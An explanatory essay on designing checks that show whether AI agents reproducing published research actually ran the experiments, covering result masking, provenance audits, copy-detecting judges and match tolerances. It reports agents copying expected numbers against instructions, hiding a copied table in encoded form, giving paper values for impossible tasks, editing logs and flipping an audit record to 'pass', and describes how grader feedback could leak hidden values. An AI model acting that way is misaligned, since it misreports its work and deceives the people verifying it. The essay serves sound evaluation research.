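*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' scores with and without the results in the paper, using 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers. The researchers removed the figures and any values that hinted at the answer to a task. When they left the values in, some agents scored 15 to 20% higher or more because they copied answers, although the instructions prohibited this. The agents often copied after several failed attempts at the computation. With the values masked and better instructions, the researchers saw no evidence of cheating in the final runs.

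Ye and colleagues also took away the agents' ability to run code and made them guess every answer. The guesses were right between 1.8% and 8.3% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. A correct guess could come from memory, luck or clues left in the masked paper. They warn that the test doesn't give a strict upper limit, but it needs few resources, and anyone who masks a paper could run it before trusting an agent's matches.

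The three approaches leave different amounts of information in the paper. Suppose the paper on the image classifier contains the sentence "After 90 epochs, blending raises accuracy from 81.3% to 84.3%, a gain of three points." An epoch is one pass through the training data. The table shows what an agent might read under each approach, assuming the first removes only results written in digits.

| Approach | What the agent reads | What it can still learn about the result |
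|---|---|---|
| Remove numerical results, as in Kim and colleagues | "After 90 epochs, blending raises accuracy from [blank] to [blank], a gain of three points." | The direction and the size of the gain |
| Remove values that hint at the answer, as in Ye and colleagues | "After 90 epochs, blending raises accuracy from [blank] to [blank], a gain of [blank]." | The direction |
| Write a new methods description, as in Kohler and colleagues | "Train both classifiers for 90 epochs and report the test accuracy of each." | Almost nothing |

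Each approach works only if the agent can't open the original, as some agents could in the reproduction test of Liu and colleagues.

### What masking leaves behind

Even careful masking leaves clues in the wording. A search for digits would flag details that the agent needs, such as "ages 25 to 64", but miss results stated in words, such as "accuracy nearly doubled". *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) examined 30 scripts flagged for copying results and found that in three, the agent had inferred the results from the text around a masked table.

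A newly written methods description avoids most of these problems, but Kohler and colleagues still include the paper's title with theirs. Some titles reveal the main finding. One of the 48 papers is called *Decentralization Can Increase Cooperation Among Public Officials*, so the agent can read the direction of the main effect before it opens the data. The title may also help a model recall the paper. The researchers could have left the title out, since the agent doesn't need it to run the analysis.

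The instructions for writing the description call for the expected sample size of each analysis, and their example includes "N = 1,365". But the agent also has to fill in the number of observations, so the description may give away some of the answers. Numbers of observations make up 1,701 of the 14,214 cells, or about one in eight. This wouldn't affect the sign agreement or the other results for coefficients, but the letter grades include these cells.

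Sample sizes are also useful to an honest agent. If the description gives a sample of 1,365 people and the agent's filters leave 1,412, the agent can detect its mistake. A later version of the instructions, which the researchers tried on ten papers, treats the number of observations in a regression as a result and forbids it. Either choice is defensible, but an agent that has been given the sample size shouldn't get credit for reporting it.

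The system also writes a plotting template for each figure, with labels, reference lines and approximate axis ranges. These ranges can reveal information about the results because they usually depend on them, although Kohler and colleagues describe the template as free of results. If a figure plots the same effect as a table and its axis runs from 0 to 0.4, the coefficient missing from the table is probably positive and below 0.4. Wider standard ranges, or no ranges at all, would fix this, but the reproduced figure would look less like the original.

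The layout of an empty table also gives clues about the results. Its rows and columns show which comparisons the authors thought worth publishing, and a reader who knows the field can often guess the direction of the result in the first row. Removing the layout would make the results much harder to compare, because the grader has to know which number belongs in each cell.

Sometimes the question contains part of the answer. One task in *ReplicationBench* asks for the positions of the three peaks in the distribution of black hole masses. The number of peaks is a finding of the analysis, but the task gives it away, so an agent that finds two or four peaks can tell from the question that something is wrong. The task could ask for all the peaks instead, but the grader would then have to handle answers of different lengths.

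The earlier test of changing the hidden value would find many of these leaks. Someone could edit a paper so that its main effect is negative instead of positive, run the same extraction on both versions and compare the descriptions, which should differ only by random variation in wording. The model that writes the descriptions has read all the results, so the comparison would also show whether they influence what it emphasises.

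### What masking costs

Every step between the paper and the agent can introduce mistakes. Kohler and colleagues dropped about 8% of the tables because of extraction problems. They checked 24 others by hand and found occasional small errors in wide tables and tables that ran over several pages. An error like this in the answer key would cause an agent's correct result to be marked wrong. Some reproductions also failed because the methods description was incomplete or wrong.

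A shorter description may also reduce accuracy. On ten papers, the researchers replaced the structured description with a freer one that omitted the exact table layout and the separate specification for each column. Paper grades fell by about a third of a letter grade on average, which was within the normal variation between repeated runs.

Mismatches most often arose because the papers left out details that were in the authors' code. In one case, the data contained several codes for political support, and the paper didn't explain which ones meant support for the Democrats. One agent chose the wrong pair of codes and got a D for the table, while another chose the right pair and got a B.

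Hiding the results makes this kind of problem harder to solve. With the published table, an agent could have tried both pairs and kept the one that matched. A careful human might do the same, and would probably be right about the codes. But an agent can use the same method to adjust an analysis until it agrees with the paper, and a barrier that prevents this also prevents the legitimate use.

Units cause a similar problem. Some of the agents' coefficients were very far from the originals. According to an informal inspection, most of these cases came from differences in scale, such as a table in dollars and data in cents. The agents could have found the right scale by looking at the published numbers. The researchers' grading program corrects some of these differences by rescaling values that are off by a power of ten. A better solution is to state the units in the description, since they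 are part of the method.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) measured the advantages and disadvantages of withholding a paper. They gave two agents the data and code from 54 studies, with identifying details removed, and ran the same 221 tasks with and without the paper's PDF. In ten of the tasks, missing data or code made the result impossible to reproduce, and the right answer was to report this. They averaged the figures over three runs.

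| Measure | Claude Code, no paper | Claude Code, with paper | Codex, no paper | Codex, with paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 221 tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Correct, 10 impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 100% | 90.0% |
| No answer because the code failed | 0% | 0% | 17.8% | 12.2% |

On the impossible tasks, both agents were right every time without the paper. With it, Claude Code was wrong in 11 of 30 attempts and Codex in 3. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis couldn't run. There are only ten such tasks, but the agents couldn't have got those numbers by running the analysis, so the effect is unusually clear.

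On the remaining 211 tasks, access to the paper raised Claude Code's accuracy from about 93% to 96% and Codex's from about 60% to 64%. Some of this gain may come from copying, since a copied number counts as correct when the task is possible, so the benefit apart from copying is probably smaller than three or four points. The gain was larger for Codex, the weaker agent, which seems to have used the paper to work out how to run the code.

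Withholding the paper hurts agents more when they have to write more of the code themselves. In AutoExperiment, a GPT-4o agent with one missing function passed 35.3% of the tasks with the masked paper and 34.1% with no paper, because it could often infer the function from the surrounding code. With four functions missing, it failed every task when it didn't have the paper. A verification agent that gets no code needs a very good description of the method. Without that description or the paper, it would mostly fail, and its failures wouldn't be evidence about the result.

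Some of the lost information can be restored once the agent has submitted its numbers. In Kohler and colleagues' system, a second agent then compares the first agent's code with the original and looks for the cause of each mismatch. Human reviewers agreed that 49 of 53 differences it found were meaningful, but confirmed its explanation of the source of the error in only 33 of 49 cases. This second agent can safely see the published results as long as the first agent's numbers stay fixed. If someone then corrects the analysis and runs it again, the new result was not produced with the published results hidden, so the final report should give the numbers from both runs.

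## Results left in the code and data

Masking a paper is not enough if the same numbers are in the authors' code release. Authors who publish their code often include its output in results files, logs and notebooks. A notebook stores code with the output from its last run, so a finished table can appear directly below the code that produced it. An agent with a perfectly masked paper on the image classifier could still open `results/table2.csv` and read 84.3%.

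In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, Baek and Pradel describe Artisan, an agent that reproduces tables from software engineering papers. They tested it on 60 tables from 23 papers. Artisan reproduced 44 and copied 2. When they removed the model that checks for copying, the number of copied tables rose to 21.

### A script instead of a number

Artisan receives a paper, a link to the paper's code and data, and one of its tables with each digit of the results replaced by a question mark. It has to submit a script that rebuilds the table from that code and data and runs without an agent's help. A reader can inspect and rerun the script, which is easier than searching a long log to find where a number came from.

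The masked table still shows how many digits each result has. In one example, 15 becomes "??" and 4 becomes "?", so the agent can tell that the first count is at least 10 and the second is below 10. Fixed-width blanks would avoid this. The masking was a response to copying during development. One agent that could see the full table stored it in the script in encoded form, because its instructions prohibited writing the table directly.

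When the agent submits a script, a grading program runs it in a fresh container, an isolated software environment without the agent's own files. The program compares the output with the hidden table and tells the agent which cells were right and what errors occurred. This rerun exposes scripts that crash or depend on something the agent did by hand. It doesn't expose copying from the code release, because the script is allowed to use what the authors published, and a one-line script that prints their results file works in a fresh container.

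If the output matches, a language model called the method judge reads the script and puts it in one of three categories. A copied-results script takes the values from the paper or from stored results. A last-mile reproduction skips slow steps, for example by starting from the authors' saved raw data and redoing only the analysis. A full reproduction does as much of the experiment as possible. Artisan accepts the last two kinds. It sends copied-results scripts back to the agent and asks for a more complete method.

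### What happened without the judge

Baek and Pradel removed parts of the system one at a time and sorted the matching scripts by hand. The table shows the results with GPT-5.1. Its last row is for mini-swe-agent, the general-purpose agent they built Artisan on.

| Version | Full reproductions | Last-mile reproductions | Copied | All matching tables, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artisan | 24 | 20 | 2 | 46 |
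| Without the method judge | 9 | 18 | 21 | 48 |
| Without the formatting tool | 17 | 18 | 9 | 44 |
| Without the rerun and comparison | 13 | 14 | 1 | 28 |
| mini-swe-agent | 9 | 5 | 12 | 26 |

Without the method judge, the system produced 48 matching tables instead of 46, but it copied 44% of the 48. Someone who compared only the match counts would have preferred that version.

The formatting tool is a language model that takes a program's raw output and fills in the masked table. Without it, agents had to lay out the table themselves, and Baek and Pradel found that they often copied the expected results instead. Some agents therefore seem to copy to avoid a tedious step. Similarly, the agents that Ye and colleagues tested often copied after several failed computations. The tool made it easier to report real results, and this reduced copying even though the judge was the same.

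Each version attempted the 60 tables once, so the difference between one copy and two means little, but the rise from 2 to 21 is far too large to be due to chance. Copying was even more common among weaker agents. When mini-swe-agent and another standard agent ran on GPT-5 mini, they produced 13 matching scripts together, all of them copies. All the models in the study date from 2025, so current agents may behave differently.

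### Where the copied numbers came from

To find the sources of the copied values, Baek and Pradel examined 30 copied-results scripts from the development and evaluation of Artisan.

| Source of the values | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Results files in the code release | 12 |
| Saved outputs in notebooks | 7 |
| The paper's PDF | 7 |
| Text around the masked table | 3 |
| A preprint the agent found online | 1 |

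The researchers had masked only the table that came with the task, so an agent could still convert its copy of the paper from PDF to text and find the expected values there. Masking the whole paper would have prevented the seven cases of copying from the PDF and perhaps the three based on the surrounding text. The other 20 cases would have remained, 19 of them from the code release. That number might have been higher, because an agent that found nothing in the PDF could have searched the repository next. The sample mixes different versions of the system, so these shares don't show how often any one agent copied results.

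Stored results can also mislead an agent. Every agent failed to reproduce the same 10 of the 60 tables. For five of these, the code release contained the paper's results, but running the code gave different ones. The answer key contained corrected values, so agents repeatedly failed by trying to match the stored results.

These five tables were among 20 cases in which the researchers found an error in the paper or its code release. The cases came from 13 of the 23 papers, all of which had passed a conference's review of their code and data. In one table, the paper gives 1.15 where the released materials give 0.15, and an agent that copied the number from the PDF would have confirmed the error. Five of the 20 cases were transcription errors like this, and nine arose because the released code or data differed from what the authors had used.

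### How well a model recognises copying

Baek and Pradel tested the method judge on the 30 copied scripts and on 60 honest scripts they had prepared as references. It identified 27 of the copied scripts and misclassified the other three as last-mile reproductions. It also misclassified 2 of the 60 honest scripts as copied.

One of these false alarms involved a script that ran an analysis, saved the result to a file and then printed the file. The judge assumed the file had come with the authors' code. Like the model that Kohler and colleagues used to look for hard-coding, the judge assesses a script by reading it. It can't run the script to find out whether a file already existed.

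Error rates like these make a match much more informative, even if the agent could see the expected value. In the first example, a faithful run matched 90% of the time and a copier always matched, so the ratio was 0.9. If the script also has to pass the judge, the ratio becomes

(0.9 × 58/60) / (1 × 3/30) = 8.7

If a match also passes the judge, the chance that the run was real rises from 50% to about 90%. This is weaker evidence than a match with an intact barrier, which gives a ratio of 18, but much stronger than a match alone.

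The true ratio may be lower because agents can try again after a rejection. If each copied script had an independent 10% chance of getting past the judge, an agent that submitted three would succeed about 27% of the time. That figure would be lower if the judge rejected the same trick every time, and higher if the agent learned which tricks work. A grader could limit the number of attempts and report how many copied scripts an agent submitted before its final script.

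A second rerun would detect some copying without relying on a model's judgement. Someone could change 84.3% to 61.7% in the authors' results file and run the script again. If the script now prints 61.7%, it copied the number from the file. If the script creates the file itself, it overwrites the false number and prints the result it computed, which would have shown that the alarm described above was false. This test would miss a script with 84.3% typed into it, so a person or model would still have to read the code.

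### Tracing a number to a command

Other researchers leave all the results visible to the agent and check the provenance of what it reports. Provenance is the recorded chain from a reported number back to the command and data that produced it. In *RECLAIM*, each agent had to submit a report listing its measurements, the log files supporting each one, and a single command to reproduce the result from a clean start.

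The auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 5, treats that report as a set of unverified claims. It traces each number to a program run and checks whether that run used the right data, settings and scale. If the logs are inconclusive, the auditor can recompute a score from the agent's saved outputs, but it doesn't repeat the experiment. If the agent reports a number from the paper as its own measurement, the whole run scores zero.

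The agents reported 128 successful reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 73. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43, and the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported fewer successes than the auditor confirmed, 19 compared with 27.

Copying from the authors' files was the main failure in nine runs. Salunkhe and colleagues define this failure as one in which the agent runs the right experiment, misses the target, finds a number in the released files that would pass, and reports that number instead. The agent in these runs therefore discarded a real measurement, which would have been useful to the reader because it might have pointed to a problem with the paper.

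All nine cases were among the 268 runs for which the authors had released code. In another 61 of those runs, the agent also carried out the experiment faithfully and missed the target. Agents that missed the target after a faithful run therefore switched to a stored number about one time in eight. The real rate is probably higher, because a language model gave each run only one label, so copying that accompanied a more serious failure wasn't counted.

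The agents could edit the command log and the transcript that the auditor relied on without being detected. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's agreement with them on whether a paper's result had been reproduced had an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. Salunkhe and colleagues don't give a separate figure for copying.

### Visible scores that don't count as measurements

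Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) state a similar policy explicitly in *ReproBridge*. They gave agents 1,029 results to reproduce from 36 machine learning papers, and left the published scores visible in both the papers and the task descriptions. An agent may read a score file that came with the code, but the scores in it never count as a measurement. In 398 of the tasks, however, the agent only has to evaluate a trained model, so it may use the one the authors released.

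After the agent finishes, an auditor traces each result through its output file and execution record to the script that produced it. Timestamps show whether the agent extracted the number after the program ran, and digital fingerprints show whether files have changed since. One agent proposes violations and another tries to refute them. The audit covers copying and four other kinds of violation, such as computing the wrong statistic or choosing which result to report after seeing the values. Wang and colleagues don't count copying separately, so their figures cover all five kinds.

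When agents worked from the authors' original code, the main auditor rejected 330 of the 3,473 results that matched numerically, or 9.5%. The share ranged from 4% for Claude Opus 5 to 20% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A second auditor, running on Opus 5, rejected only 164 of the same results. It accepted all 961 matches from agents running on Opus 5, while the main auditor, which ran on an OpenAI model, rejected 43 of them. The second auditor may be too lenient towards work by its own model, so an auditor running on another developer's model seems safer.

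Two people then checked 818 outcomes from eight papers and found 39 violations. The main auditor had caught 31 of these, missing about one in five, and the second had caught 24. Each had wrongly rejected 4 of the 779 valid results, so an audit like this seldom penalises an honest agent.

The study mainly tested whether better materials help agents reproduce results. Wang and colleagues had an agent turn each code release into a package with repaired code, a working installation, scripts for launching the experiments and a guide. With these packages, the main auditor rejected only 39 of 3,859 matching results, or 1%. Some guides even mentioned the direction or rough size of earlier results. As with Artisan's formatting tool, agents took fewer shortcuts when working honestly was easier.

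Two of the audited cases show how provenance records can fail. In one, a training pass took about 32.5 seconds, but the submitted log gave 206 seconds, a figure projected from a shorter test. The log had changed several minutes after the program ended, and a separately captured copy of the output revealed the discrepancy. In the other, the scores were genuine, but someone or something had changed an accompanying audit record from "fail" to "pass" and backdated the files. The system that runs the commands should therefore write the log somewhere the agent can't edit it.

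### Deleting results or checking provenance

Deleting the stored results prevents an agent from copying them, while a provenance check can only detect copying afterwards. But the files in a code release differ in how much they reveal and how useful they are. This made-up release is for the image classifier.

| File | What it reveals | What an honest agent loses if someone deletes it |
|---|---|---|
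| `results/table2.csv` | 84.3% | Nothing, unless other code reads the file |
| Saved outputs in `analysis.ipynb` | 84.3% | Nothing, if the code in the notebook stays |
| `logs/train.log` | The accuracy after each epoch | Help in finding out why training went wrong |
| `predictions/test.csv` | 84.3%, after a short calculation | A way to check the calculation without training |
| `checkpoints/best.pt` | About 84.3%, after evaluating the model | A way to test the authors' trained model |

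The items in the first two rows are easy to delete. Clearing a notebook's outputs leaves its code intact. Results files and notebook outputs accounted for 19 of the 30 copies in Baek and Pradel's sample.

The last two rows are harder. Half of the 60 reference scripts for Artisan and 20 of its 44 successes are last-mile reproductions, which can depend on saved raw data. Some of the full experiments take hundreds of hours, so deleting the raw data would leave no practical way to check those tables.

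Keeping the raw data, however, means giving up a strict barrier. The file of predictions would be different if the classifier had scored 61.7%, and an agent can calculate the score from that file without training anything. This calculation is still useful because it would reveal that an author had typed 84.3% for 74.3%, though not that the predictions were false. A report should therefore specify whether the agent repeated the experiment or only the final analysis.

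It is also easy to delete too little. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues gave a new agent an earlier agent's working folder, removing the results files but leaving the code, scripts and logs. Training logs usually record scores, so some results probably remained. The new agent succeeded on 81.2% of the tasks, compared with 73.9% when it started from the authors' code. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of deletion, because the folder also contained the earlier agent's work on the code.

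Leaving published numbers visible helps honest agents find their mistakes. The most common agent error in *RECLAIM*, in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing a method without checking any part of it against published numbers. One agent kept building on its version of a baseline even though it scored 54.2% and the published score was 61.4%. The more successful agents checked the parts they had rebuilt against published values before they used computing time on them. Agents can't do this if the release reveals no baselines. A compromise would be to show the classifier's 81.3% baseline and hide the 84.3% result, as long as nothing else reveals the difference.

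A provenance check is weaker than a full barrier against agents that adjust an experiment until it matches the paper, because the number they report still comes from a real command. Wang and colleagues prohibited the people who produced their reference results from repeating valid runs to get closer to the published score, and their audit covers selective reporting by agents. But an auditor can't easily tell from a log whether the agent would have kept looking for a bug if the result had been 81.0%.

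Checking provenance can catch made-up numbers and wrong statistics, which deleting the expected results can't. None of the three studies tried both policies on the same tasks, so there is no direct evidence of which leaves fewer false passes. The two policies also work well together. If one agent in ten still found the expected value after deletion and copied it, and the provenance check missed one copy in five, about 2% of agents would get a copied number through.

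Whoever runs the check could also release the files in stages. The agent would first submit a number from its own run, without access to finished results, predictions or trained models. It could then receive the predictions and repeat the paper's final calculation as a separate check. If the full experiment is too expensive, only the second stage is possible, and a match confirms only that calculation.

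## Comparing the agent's numbers with the hidden ones

If the agent works without the expected values, the grader has to keep them and compare them with the agent's results. The grader takes no part in the experiment.

Expectations can bias the grader too. If it chooses the tolerance after the agent has reported 81.0%, it may decide that 81.0% is close enough to 84.3%. Whoever prepares the task should decide beforehand which numbers the agent must report and how close they have to be. Ye and colleagues had the papers' authors set the tolerances, and had agents enter numbers in a fixed format that a program could check. Kohler and colleagues also used a program, partly because language models are not well validated as judges. A program also compares only the numbers, so a persuasive explanation can't get a wrong one accepted.

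As long as the agent can't tamper with the grader, its only new information about the expected values comes from the grader's feedback.

### Checkers with different documents

Waites built a writing system in which agents check the same draft using different documents. The system shows how software can give each checker only the access it needs, though none of its agents runs an experiment or tries to match a hidden number.

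An agent called the Composer writes a draft from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. A draft that passes goes to the Critic, which scores it from 0 to 100. If it scores below about 85, it goes back to the Composer. The system gives the Critic no function for retrieving the sources, because a reader who knows that good evidence exists may overlook gaps in the argument.

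The system completed 327 of 474 writing tasks (69%). The Corroborator checked 733 documents and labelled 381 (52%) as fabricated, meaning they contained at least one unsupported claim, which could be an exaggeration. Tasks took 4.3 rounds on average. In the 98 tasks with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last drafts.

Waites presents these figures as observations, not as a controlled experiment. There was no comparison with a Critic that could read the sources, so the effect of the barrier is unknown. Scores also rose partly because the system kept revising drafts until the Critic's score was high enough. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign that the Corroborator was discriminating between them, but random verdicts would give the same split. Only an independent check of the verdicts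 could show whether it was.

The barrier may also have leaked. According to one passage, the Critic could retrieve feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports. Those reports explain which claims the sources fail to support, so they could reveal some of what the sources contain.

One task was impossible because the Composer had to write a summary of a literature review from a search transcript that contained only titles, names and snippets. The Corroborator rejected the first draft, in which the Composer had invented themes. The third draft only listed what was in the transcript and scored 28. The fourth scored 85. In it, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives. Waites acknowledges that the system had access to material about institutional design that shaped how it expressed the refusal, so this case is weak evidence that the barrier caused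 the refusal. Still, a grader for experiments should also reward an honest refusal, as Alizadeh and colleagues did when they counted a report of missing data or code as the right answer.

### Rules for a match

Call the agent's value *x* and the expected value *e*. The strictest common rule is an exact match, in which *x* has to equal *e* to the last printed digit. Baek and Pradel's agent Artisan has to meet this standard, so it can't reproduce results that vary from run to run. A percentage rule accepts *x* if

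|*x* − *e*| / |*e*| ≤ *t*

where *t* is the tolerance, such as 0.05 for 5%. Other rules require *x* to be within 1.96 standard errors of *e*, or only to have the same sign.

Some of these rules are much easier to pass by guessing than others. Suppose a regression coefficient is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05, and an agent picks a number at random between −0.50 and 0.50.

| Rule | Values that pass | Chance that the guess passes |
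|---|---|---|
| Exact match to two decimals | 0.195 to 0.205 | 1% |
| Within 2% | 0.196 to 0.204 | 0.8% |
| Within 20% | 0.16 to 0.24 | 8% |
| Within 1.96 standard errors | 0.102 to 0.298 | 20% |
| Same sign | Anything above 0 | 50% |

The two percentage rules in the table are the limits for an A and a B in the grading scheme of Kohler and colleagues. A C allows errors of up to 40% and a D up to 60%. Larger errors and wrong signs get an E, and a missing value gets an F. An E is worth one point and an F is worth zero, so an agent scores higher by inventing a number than by leaving the cell blank. This matters little if the grades are only used to compare models, but training an agent on them would reward it for inventing numbers. Giving a blank at least as many points as a wrong number would fix this.

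Percentage rules also depend on how a result is expressed. A 5% tolerance on an accuracy of 84.3% allows a difference of 4.2 points. If the paper reports the same result as an error rate of 15.7%, the tolerance is only 0.8 points. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark for the analysis of gene activity in single cells, avoids this by letting each task use an absolute tolerance instead. It also allows one-sided limits and different margins above and below the expected value. A minimum alone is easy to pass by guessing, because any large enough number passes.

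Some benchmarks require few exact matches. In *CompMat-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on computational materials science, 105 of the 1,191 checks require an exact match, and 696 accept any value within a range or beyond a limit. But an agent has to pass every check in a task, and the 94 tasks average about 13 checks each, which makes up for some of the leniency.

### How wide the tolerance should be

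Repeating the experiment is the best way to find out how much honest runs vary, and so how wide the tolerance should be. For *CORE-Bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents rerun published code, the researchers ran each paper's code three times by hand. An agent's answer must fall within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the next run should land 95% of the time. Answers varied for only 17 of the 181 questions.

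With *n* runs that have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual interval is

*m* ± *q* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *q* comes from the *t*-distribution and is larger when there are fewer runs. Suppose three runs of the image classifier score 84.0%, 84.3% and 84.6%. Then *s* is 0.3, *q* is 4.3, and the interval goes from 82.8% to 85.8%. Ten runs with the same mean and spread would narrow it to between 83.6% and 85.0%. Extra runs by the grader therefore make guessing harder without failing more honest agents.

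A follow-up, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), includes instructions for the assistant to first round the new result to the paper's number of decimals. The assistant runs the code twice more and calculates an interval from these runs only if the rounded result doesn't match. A grader shouldn't let a verification agent supply the runs for its own interval, because erratic results would widen the interval and make a match easier.

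The next table shows what happens as the tolerance grows. It assumes that honest reruns differ from the published accuracy by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. An agent that hasn't run the experiment knows only that the accuracy is equally likely to be any value between 75% and 95%, and it guesses once. The last column is the match ratio from the first section.

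| Tolerance | Honest rerun passes | Guess passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same to one decimal | 13% | 0.5% | 26 |
| ±0.5 points | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| ±1 point | 99.9% | 10% | 10 |
| ±2 points | Nearly 100% | 20% | 5 |
| ±4.2 points (5% of 84.3%) | Nearly 100% | 42% | 2.4 |

An exact match is the strongest evidence that an agent ran the experiment, but requiring one would fail 87% of honest agents. Widening the tolerance beyond about one point helps almost no agents except those that guess.

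Researchers sometimes vary the tolerance to see whether it affects the verdicts. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), doubling the tolerance left 92% of 96 verdicts unchanged, and halving it left 88% unchanged. The overall results are therefore fairly robust, although on one task, all three Claude Code runs passed at the chosen tolerance and failed at half of it. But varying the tolerance doesn't show how easy the tasks are to guess. In the example above, going from ±1 to ±2 points would double the guesser's chances but change almost no verdicts on honest runs.

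Asking for several numbers usually works better than tightening the tolerance. Ye and colleagues give credit for a task only if every value in it is right. If a task has three independent results, and an honest agent passes each one 90% of the time while a guesser passes each one 5% of the time, the honest agent passes the whole task 73% of the time and the guesser about once in 8,000. Real results are seldom independent, because an agent that guesses the baseline correctly can better guess the other scores, so the true gain would be smaller.

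### When the grader's answer gives away the value

All these chances assume a single submission. If the agent can try again, it can also learn from the grader's feedback. Artisan's grader shows the agent which cells of a table were right and puts question marks in the others. In one example, a script produced 7,799,929 for one count, which was correct, and 168,482 for another, which should have been 260,249. The grader confirmed the first count and showed "???,???" in place of the second.

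Baek and Pradel describe this as guidance that doesn't leak the expected results. A single reply leaks only the values it confirms, but a series of replies can leak the whole table. Suppose a hidden table has twenty cells with one digit each. If the grader returns only "pass" or "fail" for the whole table, an agent that hasn't run the experiment has no realistic chance of guessing the right one among 10²⁰ possibilities. With cell-by-cell feedback, the agent can submit a table of all zeros, then all ones, and so on up to eights. Any cell still unconfirmed after these nine submissions must be a nine, so the agent can submit the correct table on the tenth.

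Longer numbers are much harder to guess under this rule. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers, and each wrong guess rules out only one of them. But telling the agent whether its number was too high or too low would let it halve the range each time and find any six-digit number within 20 submissions.

Baek and Pradel don't report an agent that worked out a table this way. Their agents had at most 30 steps for the whole task, so ten submissions would have used at least a third of them. Artisan's method judge checks a script only after the numbers match, so a script with guessed digits typed into it would get feedback before anything checked where the digits came from.

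The feedback also has benefits. One paper reported p-values after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which adjusts them for the number of tests, but for one table its code saved them before the correction. Artisan submitted the uncorrected values, and the grader reported a mismatch. Artisan then looked through the code again, realised that the paper used corrected values, and added the correction. None of the other agents reproduced this table.

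An agent without feedback would probably have reported a mismatch and left someone else to find the cause. But the feedback, like a visible results table, would also help an agent adjust its analysis until the numbers agree. Here the paper supports the correction, so the match isn't the only reason for it. Whenever an agent changes its analysis after a rejection, a grader could ask for a reason besides the match and keep the original numbers in the report.

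A grader could safely report every crash to the agent, because an error message from a crashed script normally contains no information about the expected values. When Baek and Pradel removed the step that reruns each script and compares its output, the number of scripts that crashed rose from 4 to 13, and the number with wrong results rose from 10 to 19. Both numbers rose by 9, so reporting crashes alone might preserve about half of the step's benefit.

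### Repeated questions about hidden data

Machine learning researchers have a similar problem with holdout sets, the data they keep back to test a finished model. A holdout set gives a fair score the first time. If researchers keep using the score to improve the model and retesting it on the same data, the model gradually adapts to that data and its scores become too high.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new data. A simulated analyst used the holdout set to check which variables seemed to predict the label, then built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

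Their solution, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two are closer than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst could already calculate this number, and learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
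3. If they are further apart, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget, *B*. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For *m* questions, the answers given before the budget runs out are all within *τ* of the true averages with probability at least 1 − *β*, provided that the holdout set has at least

*n* = *C* × ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*² × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*))}

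examples, where *C* is a constant. Because *m* appears only inside logarithms, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. The budget is a tighter limit. It has to grow more slowly than *n*², a restriction that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) later tried to relax. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that each question asks for the average of values between 0 and 1. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, although the researchers used settings that the proof doesn't cover.

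*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) adapted the idea to competitions where teams submit predictions many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its method compares each submission's error rate with the team's best so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it shows the old score. With a step of 0.01, a team's score can improve only about a hundred times, so most submissions reveal very little.

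With a suitable step, the gap between the score on the leaderboard and the true error rate of the best submission is, with high probability, at most about

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

after *k* submissions on *n* test examples. A leaderboard that shows every score can be wrong by about √(*k*/*n*). Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples give 0.12 for the Ladder and 0.32 for the ordinary leaderboard. This proof again assumes independent examples, and it covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. On 1,785 submissions from a real competition, a version that chooses its own step size produced almost the same rankings as the original leaderboard.

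### What this means for a few hidden numbers

Neither error bound helps much when the hidden data are a few results from a paper. If a table has twenty cells and the agent submits ten times, the Ladder's formula gives a bound of 0.64, which is too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader also has a different aim from a competition, because it has to keep the numbers themselves secret. A competition needs scores that reflect how well a model would do on new data, and it does little harm if a team works out some of the test labels.

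Using the algorithms directly could even make a leak worse. Thresholdout freely confirms that two averages are close, so an agent that hadn't run the experiment could submit 84.1% and learn that the hidden value was close to it. If the Ladder treated the distance from the hidden 84.3% as the error rate and used a step of one point, an agent that submitted 80% would learn that it was about four points off. It could then find the value to within a point by trying 84% and, if necessary, 76%.

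A simpler argument from Dwork and colleagues does carry over, because it needs neither a large sample nor independent examples. Suppose any fixed guess passes with a probability of at most *β*, and the feedback before the last submission could have taken *K* different forms. If the agent hasn't run the experiment, its last submission is one fixed guess for each form of the feedback. Adding up the *K* probabilities shows that this submission passes with a probability of at most *K* × *β*.

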